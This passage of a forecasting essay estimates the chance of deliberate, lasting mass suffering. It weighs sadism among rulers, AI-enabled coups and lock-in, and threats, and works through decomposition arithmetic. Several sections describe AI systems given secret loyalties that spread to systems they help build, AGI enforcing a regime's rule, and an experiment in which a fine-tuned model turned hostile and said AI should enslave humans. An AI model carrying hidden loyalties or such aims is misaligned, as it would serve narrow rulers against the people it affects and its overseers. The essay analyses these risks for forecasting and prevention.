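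| Share of the population with the wish | Half as likely to win power | Equally likely | Twice as likely | Four times as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 15% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 64% |

A fourfold advantage can build up from smaller ones. Someone who has to win three contests to reach the top, and is 1.6 times as likely as others to win each one, is about four times as likely to get there. Weak correlations can also have large effects at the extremes. If psychopathy and success in gaining power both followed a bell curve, with the correlation of 0.07 found in the workplace studies, the most psychopathic 5% would be about twice as likely as others to be among the most successful one in a million. A correlation of 0.14 would make them about four times as likely.

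These calculations are about psychopathy, though, and a ruthless person doesn't necessarily want anyone to suffer. If ruthlessness helps people gain political power, those who want others to suffer benefit only to the extent that they are more ruthless than average. Their advantage could therefore be much smaller than that of psychopaths. They could even be less likely than average to gain power, if voters or allies find them alarming and keep them out.

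The chance that at least one ruler has the wish also depends on the number of rulers. If each of ten successive rulers independently had a 17% chance of having it, the chance that at least one did would be 85%. Somebody with the wish will therefore probably govern a large country at some point over a few centuries, and the more important question is what that person could do. A permanent world dictator would be the only ruler, so the chance would be 17%.

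### From a survey answer to an institution

Today's governments provide a rough check on how often the wish leads to action. If 15% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell and were as likely as anyone else to gain power, about 30 of the world's roughly 200 heads of government would want one. If they were four times as likely as others to gain power, about 80 would. None of these rulers could make suffering last forever, but each could probably afford a small hell, such as a prison with 1,000 inmates. Yet none of the eight institutions described earlier had suffering as its declared purpose. Either far fewer people sincerely have the wish than the survey implies, or very few act on it.

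Both are probably true. Creating an institution takes more than agreeing with a statement, because it requires money and the support of other people. A ruler who wants wrongdoers to suffer usually wants other things more, and may see ordinary prisons as sufficient. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky begins his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of making Hitler suffer, but he insists he would never want to act on it. The fantasy also concerns one man responsible for millions of deaths, which is very different from wanting eternal pain for 1% of humanity.

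Older evidence suggests that people can express more hostility than they act on. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. When he later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests, which is easier to say about hypothetical guests in a letter than to a polite couple at the desk.

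People can also do worse things than they or others would predict. Before Milgram ran his obedience experiments, psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to give the strongest electric shock. In his best-known version, 26 of 40 did. A ruler who wants people to suffer therefore doesn't need staff who want the same thing, as long as enough of them follow orders. The number of people who want others to suffer matters mainly because it affects how likely one of them is to gain power.

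Althaus and his co-authors hope their survey participants would not act on their answers. But they warn that a sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on a wish almost as easy as stating it, because the AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it.

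## Whether new technology makes the past a poor guide

The number of camps that past rulers built might badly understate the danger if AI could carry out a ruler's wishes almost as soon as he stated them. It might also overstate the danger, because AI could do the work for which many of those rulers wanted captives. We can't settle this from history for Level 3, since nobody has had the means to attempt it. A forecaster has to ask which of the old motives and limits would remain.

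### When machines can do the work

American slavery existed because planters wanted labour, and the Gulag existed partly for the same reason. If machines could do every job more cheaply than captives, who need food and guards, that motive would disappear.

Earlier machines often increased the demand for forced labour. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, invented in 1793, took over the slow job of removing seeds from cotton. Planters could then sell far more of it, so they wanted more slaves to grow and pick it. The internet has also created a new kind of forced labour. The UN Human Rights Office estimated in 2023 that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. In both cases machines did part of the work and made captives more valuable for the rest. AI that could do all of the work would remove the need for captives' labour, so the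 argument that automation reduces forced labour is stronger for very advanced AI than for anything that comes before it.

Rulers have also wanted captives for other reasons. The prisons in Syria and North Korea served mainly to remove opponents and frighten everyone else, and a ruler with robot workers may still want to do both. The robots could also be victims if digital minds can suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatical regimes might profit from exploiting such minds, however much the minds suffered. Most of that suffering would be incidental, but any pain a regime used to make them work would count as deliberate.

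In Xinjiang, in western China, surveillance led to more detention. Documents leaked in 2019 show that a police data system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Surveillance might also make coerced confessions unnecessary, since police who can trace everyone's movements and messages have less reason to beat information out of a suspect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help repression, such as pooling huge amounts of personal data, appear under every type of regime and don't require advanced or accurate AI.

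Interrogators who want a false confession, as those at Tuol Sleng did, also have no use for accurate information. But such interrogators could now fake a video of the prisoner confessing, so AI might do more to end torture for propaganda than torture for information.

### Weak fanatics and stronger norms

Fanatical regimes are currently weak. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they account for about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, compared with roughly 75% of output for liberal democracies. Dogma also makes fanatics worse at science and strategy. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics", and Islamic State wasted resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named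 it as the site of the final battle.

Handicaps like these take time to have an effect, and a fanatical movement may not need long to do great harm. Fewer than 25 years separated the founding of the Nazi Party from the Holocaust. Fanatical regimes can also let their engineers think freely about weapons while punishing free thought elsewhere, which is how Nazi Germany got the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union got nuclear weapons. A regime that couldn't develop advanced AI might steal it. The essay also estimates, very roughly, that 6–12% of people are ideological fanatics, so a new movement would have plenty of potential supporters. The weakness of today's fanatical regimes is therefore a good reason to lower a forecast for the next decade, but a much weaker reason to lower a forecast covering a century.

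Norms against torture, which European courts once openly ordered, have spread too. More than 170 states have now joined the Convention against Torture, and hardly any government defends the practice by name. But many of those states still torture people, and public opposition may be weaker than the treaty's wide membership suggests. In surveys by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the share of people who thought it acceptable to torture a captured enemy fighter for information rose from 28% in 1999 to 36% in 2016.

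A norm restrains a ruler who needs the approval of voters, allies or his own officials. If AI made him independent of all of them, the norm would restrain him only if he believed in it.

### The wish to do good and the wish to do harm

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more general reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. As people gain more control over what happens, deliberate good should therefore come to outweigh deliberate harm.

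*Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, adds that few people today have values about the cosmos as a whole, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Its guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people who would always find a use for more resources as in the general population. Altruists could also pay indifferent people to behave better. For example, if most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well at low cost, a minority who did care could pay them to do so.

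The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because many people who want others to suffer believe they are doing good. A survey participant who would create a hell for evil people presumably thinks of it as justice. Paying such people to stop also works badly. A farmer who wants cheap meat can accept money to keep his animals in better conditions, but someone who thinks heretics deserve pain may see any deal as a betrayal.

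Wealth could weaken the asymmetry further. Forethought points out that very rich people may run out of ordinary things to buy and spend on whichever wishes are hardest to satisfy. For some, that could include revenge they would never have paid for when they were poorer.

Even if MacAskill is right, the asymmetry is stronger evidence that the future will be good on balance than that nobody will cause a Level 3 event. If altruists controlled half of all resources and sadists controlled 1%, the altruists might create far more happiness than the sadists created suffering, but the suffering would still happen. The asymmetry lowers the forecast probability of a Level 3 event only if altruists use their power to stop sadists or to keep them from gaining power.

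### What used to limit cruelty

In the harshest institutions of the past, the people treated worst soon died, which limited how long their suffering lasted. Better medicine could keep such victims alive longer. Digital minds, if they can suffer, would remove the limit, because a computer could run them for as long as it had power. This is the largest change that technology could make to the scale of suffering, but nobody knows whether digital minds can be conscious.

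Cost mainly restrains people who only weakly want others to suffer. If holding a captive cost $1,000 a year (an invented figure), holding a million would cost $1 billion a year. That is about 3% of North Korea's economy, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts at $30 billion. In an economy 100 times as large, it would be 0.03%, which a ruler might spend on a whim. But the ruler of the richer economy could also afford to treat prisoners well, so the lower relative cost raises the estimated likelihood of deliberate suffering only for rulers who want it.

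Guards' reluctance probably did little to limit cruelty. The historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion of about 500 men whose commander offered in July 1942 to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to shoot Jewish villagers. Only about a dozen accepted at first. But a cruel ruler still needed many guards. In January 1945 the Nazi camps had about 41,000 guards for 714,000 prisoners, or one for every 17. At that ratio, a million prisoners would require nearly 60,000 guards, any of whom might talk, take bribes or change sides.

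Soldiers and police matter more as a limit on how long a ruler stays in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that they can refuse orders, and that they can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Automated forces would weaken both checks. A state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

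However, AI forces could also refuse orders. If developers trained them to reject unlawful commands, every robot in an army might refuse at once, which human soldiers seldom do. So automation could strengthen or remove this limit, depending on whom the systems obey.

None of the most totalitarian regimes discussed in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* fell to internal protest. A ruler who could make revolt impossible would therefore be removing a threat that was already small.

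### Taking power with few helpers

A coup used to need many conspirators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), about AI systems that companies use internally, warns that a small group with highly advanced systems could carry one out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to others they helped build. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy and hacking.

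Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Qureshi reports her view that laws, elections and the threat of strikes could continue to exist but lose their effect on an elite with a vast AI workforce. A strike, for example, puts pressure on employers only if they need the strikers' work.

A small lead in AI could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth keeps speeding up, whoever is ahead will pull further ahead, even if everyone follows the same growth path. A one-year lead gives the leader 9% more output than a rival when output doubles every eight years, but about 100% more when it doubles every year. The leader could then use a temporary advantage to secure permanent dominance. This assumes that rivals can't catch up by copying or stealing the technology. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, cited in *Long-term risks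 from ideological fanaticism*, gave a 74% chance that several powers would share transformative AI.

The step from concentrated power to deliberate suffering needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Most ambitious people don't want to build torture camps. Coups that need little violence might even attract less cruel plotters than past coups did, so successful coups could become more common while a smaller share of them put a cruel person in charge.

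### Keeping power indefinitely

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a hypothetical dominant government that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The government would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
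2. It gives this AGI control of the police and the army, or builds military and police systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original copy to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their goal.

A dictator could use the same method to preserve his own orders. He might also stay in power longer than rulers usually can. Forethought describes a hypothetical Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates of himself. A ruler who could choose the next generation's values could create subjects who sincerely supported him. That would make his rule more secure, but it would also remove a motive for cruelty, because he would not need to terrorise people who would never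 rebel. Such a permanent ruler would torture people only if he wanted their suffering for its own sake.

None of this technology has to exist when the ruler takes power. A government that can secure itself for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the periods keep doubling and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If it instead had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about one in 40,000. The chance of such long rule therefore depends almost entirely on whether a regime gets safer as it ages, and the historical evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that rulers want to stay in power.

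Critics can reply that history has always been in flux and that every supposedly eternal empire has fallen. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles. It argues that deaths and new inventions upset the existing order, but that a civilisation could cure ageing and might eventually run out of things to invent. However, the analogy shows only that flux can end, and the argument about ageing and invention depends on technologies that nobody has built. The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That may be a good objection to the claim that such a power could last forever, but a billion years would be more than enough for a Level 3 event.

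A regime could become permanent without controlling the whole world. North Korea has survived with a tiny economy partly because attacking it would be so dangerous. If advanced weapons or the distances between stars gave defenders an even greater advantage, a weak regime could hold its territory indefinitely. Attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches, but they might never overcome these new defences if there were nothing left to invent. Other governments might also leave the regime alone because they respected its sovereignty or doubted that its digital victims could feel anything.

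*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore warns about fanatics who control as little as 1% of the universe that people could reach. In a civilisation with 10,000 times as many people as today, a regime ruling 1% of them would govern 100 times the world's present population. The small size of today's fanatical states is reassuring, but a forecaster can't rely on a small share if the total population becomes vast.

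### Threats

Someone can gain from threatening to cause suffering even if they don't care whether anyone suffers. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the suffering is deliberate, although neither of them wanted it.

Threats can be profitable even when they usually fail, if the threatener loses little by carrying them out. Imagine that Alice would gain 100 if Bob gave in and lose 1 if she had to carry out her threat. With a 10% chance that he gives in, her expected gain is 10 and her expected loss is 0.9, so she would profit from making such threats even though she would carry out nine in every ten. Unlike forced labour, this kind of instrumental cruelty would not become obsolete as technology improved, and it would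 become more profitable as people who care about suffering grew richer.

For a threat to work, Bob has to believe that Alice will carry it out. Fanatics may have an advantage, because people tend to believe their threats more readily than their promises. Alice also has to think that Bob might give in. If he could convince everyone that he never would, nobody would have a reason to threaten him, but such a reputation is hard to establish. Brian Jenkins (2018), of the research organisation RAND, found little persuasive evidence that the American policy of making no concessions to kidnappers deters kidnappings.

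AI might let Bob commit to never paying, but it might equally let Alice commit to carrying out her threat, and the advantage could go to whoever committed first. Laws could ban such threats, but Forethought is not sure that every group would accept a ban or that it would last.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats could make the future worse than nothing if nobody prevents them. But Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats in depth, and there is little public research on them, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them. A forecaster can conclude that threats are a plausible route to Level 3, but has hardly any evidence about how often people would make them or carry them out.

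### AI systems with cruel aims

An AI system could itself aim to cause suffering. The best evidence that training can produce something like malice comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user, and then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so it apparently depended on the deception as well as the insecure code.

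This is good evidence that developers can create hostile behaviour without meaning to. It is much weaker evidence that a system would have a lasting goal of making anyone suffer, since a system can give hostile answers without such a goal. OpenAI researchers also found that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

Cruelty could also arise from how AI systems deal with one another, as in the toy example of Macé et al., in which systems learn harsh punishments that they never have to carry out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a 2025 list by Taylor of properties that would make powerful AI systems more dangerous in this way, including spite, heavy punishment of wrongdoers and a lack of skill in calming conflicts.

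The essay also speculates that a system eager to please a religious fanatic might create the hell he believes in, even if he never asked for it. No experiment has shown anything close to that. Most goals a system might acquire by accident would probably make it indifferent to suffering rather than cruel. But if a system did become cruel, the record of human rulers would be a poor guide to how long the cruelty would last, because the system would not age and could use copies of itself as guards.

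### Intended and unintended suffering in the long run

One commenter doubted that fanatics deserved so much attention. He estimated that wild animals already suffer between a thousand and a thousand trillion times as much as the victims of any ideological atrocity, so he worried more about people who might preserve that suffering because they find nature beautiful.

Althaus replied that people who love nature don't want animals to suffer. If technology could remove the pain and keep the forests, many of them might accept, especially in exchange for something else. Wild animals continue to suffer mostly because people can do little about it. Someone who wants heretics to suffer would refuse such an offer, so greater power would increase the suffering he causes. Althaus added that wild animal suffering would become an s-risk only if people spread it to other stars and refused every attempt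 to reduce it, which he thought would itself be a kind of fanaticism.

His reply is convincing about which motives would survive if remedies became cheap, but he assumes that somebody will care enough to use the remedies. As with factory farming, greater capability could increase the suffering of digital workers if the most efficient way to train them turned out to be painful. People might then never look for a painless method, particularly if they doubted that the workers could feel anything. The critic's range also spans twelve orders of magnitude, so we can't tell from the present figures how large a future based on either motive would be.

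The disagreement affects how much of the total danger a forecast of Level 3 events covers. If the critic is right, that could be a very small part. The disagreement does not change the probability of a Level 3 event, because Level 3 counts only deliberate suffering.

### Which limits matter most

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each limit matters if technology removes it and leaves the others in place.

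| Limit removed | Effect on a Level 2 forecast | Effect on a Level 3 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Victims die under severe treatment | Moderate | Very large if digital minds can suffer |
| Rulers need guards, soldiers and officials | Large | Moderate |
| Captives are expensive to hold | Small | Moderate |
| Subjects can revolt | Small | Small |
| Rulers die | Small | Small |
| Outsiders can intervene | Moderate | Large |

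The death of a ruler ranks low because the prison systems of North Korea and Syria both outlived the men who built them. For most of the limits, removal would matter more if others were removed too. For example, a regime that faces five independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year, would last about 20 years on average. Removing one danger would extend that to 25 years, removing four would extend it to 100, and removing all five would let the regime last indefinitely.

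The last danger to disappear therefore makes the greatest difference, and it would probably be outside intervention. A ruler with loyal AI could deal with plotters, protesters and his own old age, but he couldn't control a foreign rival with equally good AI. For Level 3, a forecaster should pay most attention to whether such rivals will exist, whether they could reach him, and whether they would care enough to act.

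Scale matters as much as permanence. A system the size of the Gulag would need tens of thousands of years to match the earlier illustrative total for all severe human suffering, while a regime with a billion captives would need only a century. Evidence that digital minds can suffer would therefore raise a Level 3 forecast more than almost any political event. For Level 2, which human guards have already made possible at least once, the most important change would be an army and police force that always obeyed one person.

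## Multiplying the steps to reach an estimate

A forecaster who can't judge the chance of a Level 3 event as a whole can try to judge the steps that lead to it, and multiply. This is decomposition. For an event that a powerful actor brings about on purpose, four steps will do:

P(event) = P(power is concentrated) × P(the holder wants lasting suffering, given that) × P(the means exist, given both) × P(nothing stops it, given all three).

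"Given" means that the forecaster assumes the earlier steps have already happened, which can change a factor a lot. In the earlier calculation of who wins power, 5% of the population wanted others to suffer, but they made up 17% of the winners if they were four times as likely as anyone else to succeed. The second factor is therefore 17%, and using 5% instead would make the final answer less than a third as large.

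The table shows what evidence there is for each factor, with the illustrative ranges used in the worked example below.

| Factor | Main evidence | What nobody has observed | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power is concentrated | Past empires and coups, arguments about AI | One actor with secure power over most of the world | 0.05–0.5 |
| The holder wants lasting suffering | Surveys, experiments, a few studies of leaders | What a ruler does when nothing restrains him | 0.01–0.2 |
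| The means exist | The size and cost of past camps | Whether digital minds can suffer | 0.1–0.9 |
| Nothing stops it | How past regimes ended | A regime defended by very advanced AI | 0.1–0.9 |

The third factor has the least evidence. Historians know a good deal about how regimes fell, and psychologists have at least asked people whether they would create a hell, but there is no accepted test for whether a digital mind suffers. Without digital minds that can suffer, a ruler would need something like the billion captives mentioned earlier, 250 times as many people as the United States held in slavery in 1860. The range of 0.1 to 0.9 is wide because we know so little about this factor.

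### Caplan's estimate for world totalitarianism

One published estimate comes close to the first factor. In a post for Econlib (2008) that quotes his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this estimate involves guesswork.

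In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian regimes failed to last because of something inherent in totalitarianism or just because of luck. Hitler lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends on finding successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn tends to demoralise them. A world government would have no such rivals. So the political development he fears most is a move towards world government, and the technology he fears most is anything that solves the problem of succession.

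He also estimated how the 5% would change under various conditions. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours quotes these figures in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, and parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
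| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In a passage Econlib quotes, he explains that genetic screening matters because political orientation is partly heritable, so a regime could use tests to defend itself.

We can use the last row to check his numbers against each other. A world government would leave only one country, so the 5% should roughly equal the chance that one forms within a thousand years, multiplied by 25%. That implies a 20% chance of a world government. Anyone who finds this too high or too low would change the 5% in proportion.

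A reader of Caplan's 2005 post argued that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another reader replied that under a world federation, a would-be despot would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers, a foreign enemy. This is a fair point about how dictators gain power, but it is less relevant to how long they keep it.

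An earlier version of the profile by 80,000 Hours described Caplan's figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and called the true risk much lower. But Caplan's definition requires only a thousand years, so the two weren't estimating the same event. The newer version quotes him correctly and offers its own rough decomposition for the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself permanently
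- a 25% chance that somebody tries, given that
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, given both

The product is 0.3%. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, so the two estimates are fairly close. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure for the last step partly because it expects people to resist, so the estimate would be too low if everyone relied on it and resisted less. Raising that step from 5% to 25% would raise the product to 1.6%.

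Neither number fits neatly into the four-factor formula. A totalitarian world government might have no interest in causing more suffering than it needs to stay in power, and a cruel ruler might need to control only one country. Caplan's event also includes lasting a thousand years, which overlaps with the fourth factor. A forecaster who used his 5% as the first factor and multiplied by the full fourth factor would count the same obstacle twice. With the average values calculated below, this double counting would lower the estimate from about 0.0012 to 0.0004.

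### A worked example

The product of the four factors estimates the probability that a Level 3 event will begin within the next thousand years. If all four are at the bottom of their ranges, the product is 0.000005. If all are at the top, it is about 0.08, which is 16,000 times as large.

To narrow this down, the forecaster has to decide which values within each range are more likely. Suppose each factor is log-uniform, meaning that intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. The second factor is then as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose also that the factors are independent. For a log-uniform factor between a and b, the median is √(ab) and the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a).

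| Factor | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Power is concentrated | 0.158 | 0.195 |
| The holder wants lasting suffering | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| The means exist | 0.300 | 0.364 |
| Nothing stops it | 0.300 | 0.364 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |

(Medians can't usually be multiplied like this. It works here because each factor is symmetric around its median on a log scale.)

The mean is higher because a probability has more room to rise above the median than to fall below it. If the true figure is equally likely to be ten times 0.001 or a tenth of it, the higher value is 0.009 above 0.001 and the lower value is only 0.0009 below it. Their average is about 0.005, five times 0.001. In the worked example, only about a quarter of the possible combinations give a product above the mean.

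A decision about expected suffering should use the mean, because someone who is unsure of the probability must average over its possible values. Using the median here would understate the risk implied by the forecaster's own assumptions by more than half. Caplan applies the same expected-cost logic to his own work. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people costs $70 billion, and a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. He also says he has never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism, which is consistent with a small mean.

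However, the mean depends heavily on the most pessimistic values. About half of the 0.0016 comes from the 10% of combinations with the highest products. The mean also depends on the log-uniform assumption, which the evidence doesn't require. If every value in each range were equally likely instead, the mean would be 0.007, more than four times as high.

### When the steps are correlated

Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten regiments obey its leader, and each has a 50% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about one in 1,000. But if nine of them wait to see what the first one does and copy it, the chance is 50%. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives the wrong answer in the second case because once the first regiment has obeyed, the others are certain to follow.

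Correct conditional probabilities solve this problem but leave another that is easier to miss. The forecaster is unsure about each factor, and the errors may go in the same direction. For example, two factors might each be equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If they vary independently, their average product is 0.25. If they are always both low or both high, it is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41.

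Three of the four factors depend on how capable AI becomes and whom it obeys. Very capable systems could help one person take power, run huge numbers of minds and defeat any resistance. If these three factors move together completely, so that all reach the top of their ranges at once, their product ranges from 0.0005 to 0.405 and is itself log-uniform, with a mean of (0.405 − 0.0005)/ln(810), or 0.060. Multiplying by 0.063 for the remaining factor, the wish, gives 0.0038, more than twice the earlier mean of 0.0016. The median stays at 0.0006, so a forecaster who looked only at the median would miss the correction.

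The second factor may depend on AI as well. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would like to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, whose members would usually have to share the motive. The terrorist groups that did share it, such as Aum Shinrikyo, were far from capable of acting on it. A ruler's staff, by contrast, need only follow orders, and if machines replaced them, the ruler could act even on a wish that nobody else would tolerate.

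Other connections lower the estimate. Coups that need little violence may attract less cruel plotters. If the first two factors moved in exactly opposite directions and the others stayed independent, the mean would fall to just under 0.001. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* also raises the possibility that sadism goes along with traits that make an agent worse at keeping control over the long-term future. I expect the shared dependence on AI to matter more, so 0.0016 is probably too low for these ranges, but this is a judgement about technology nobody has seen.

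### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures he should then have had a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. As Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, explains it, people list many stages, multiply, and get a tiny number for one or more of these reasons:

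1. They don't make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones. Even people who try to do this rarely change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing it.
2. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome.
3. They avoid probabilities near 100%, so every added stage lowers the result. A sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

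The fourth factor in the formula, "nothing stops it", illustrates the third of these mistakes. It could be split into six stages: no foreign attack, no revolt, no palace coup, no failed succession, no technical breakdown and no change of heart. If each stage is given 70%, the product is 12%. If each is then split in two and every half is given 70%, the product falls to 1.4%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. To keep the factor at its mean of 36%, each of the twelve stages would need a probability of about 92%, which would seem too high to a forecaster who has been warned about overconfidence.

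Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that the only other route he took seriously, reviving the frozen body, had less than a 0.1% chance. He would have signed up if the result had been high enough, so he wasn't looking for a low answer. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and thought this was a reason to trust such models less.

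Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. A commenter on his Facebook post who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament, recalled that the team's best forecasters used the method all the time. But *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method gives systematically low answers, although its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

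The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so it can't be a fallacy. The dispute is about whether people can estimate the inputs. Silver's failure is weak evidence that they can't, because somebody who makes many 2% forecasts should sometimes see one come true. But the method's successes come from fields where people get feedback. A business, for example, can count how many visitors drop out at each step and correct its figures. Nobody has observed an attempt at Level 3, and without that feedback, four broad factors seem safer than twenty narrow ones.

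### Leaving out other routes

Multiplying the four factors gives the probability of one route to Level 3. If there are other routes, the product is too low an estimate for Level 3 as a whole.

This seems to happen in 80,000 Hours' own calculation. Its article lists four ways that totalitarianism could become permanent, including one in which a regime entrenches itself in a single large country with technology it copied or stole. The article suggests that taking over one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Yet the last step of the calculation requires a "decisive advantage" over rivals, which such a regime might not need. So the 0.3% estimate seems to leave out at least part of what the article presents as the main danger.

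For Level 3, the clearest omission from the formula is a threat that somebody carries out, which requires neither a wish for suffering nor control of the world. Here is an illustrative estimate for this second route, with each step conditional on the ones before:

- Rival powers have the means to threaten suffering on this scale: 0.2
- One of them makes such a threat: 0.2
- The other side refuses: 0.5
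- The threatener carries it out in full: 0.05

The product is 0.001. If the two routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)(1 − 0.001), or about 0.0026. Adding the two chances gives the same answer because the overlap is so small. A third route, in which an AI system acquires cruel aims of its own, would need another set of steps unless the forecaster already counts the system as a possible holder of power.

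Omitted routes can also make two forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. A database compiled by Aird (2020) includes Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and James Fodor's reply that the chance is 0.05%. Fodor's figure is 200 times lower, but Aird notes that it covers only one pathway. Fodor was answering Ord directly, so they do disagree, but the ratio doesn't show by how much.

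### Why detailed scenarios seem likelier

Adding steps tends to lower an estimate, but describing the steps as a story can raise it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too. Readers might likewise judge a story about a dictator who seizes power with AI and builds a hell to be more likely than its least likely step.

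Listing routes has a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The researchers called this unpacking. Kaufman had the same problem with the first version of his cryonics model, whose many "other" categories together gave a 75% chance of failure.

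Tversky and Koehler's explanation, support theory, holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Splitting a description into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together usually get more support than the whole.

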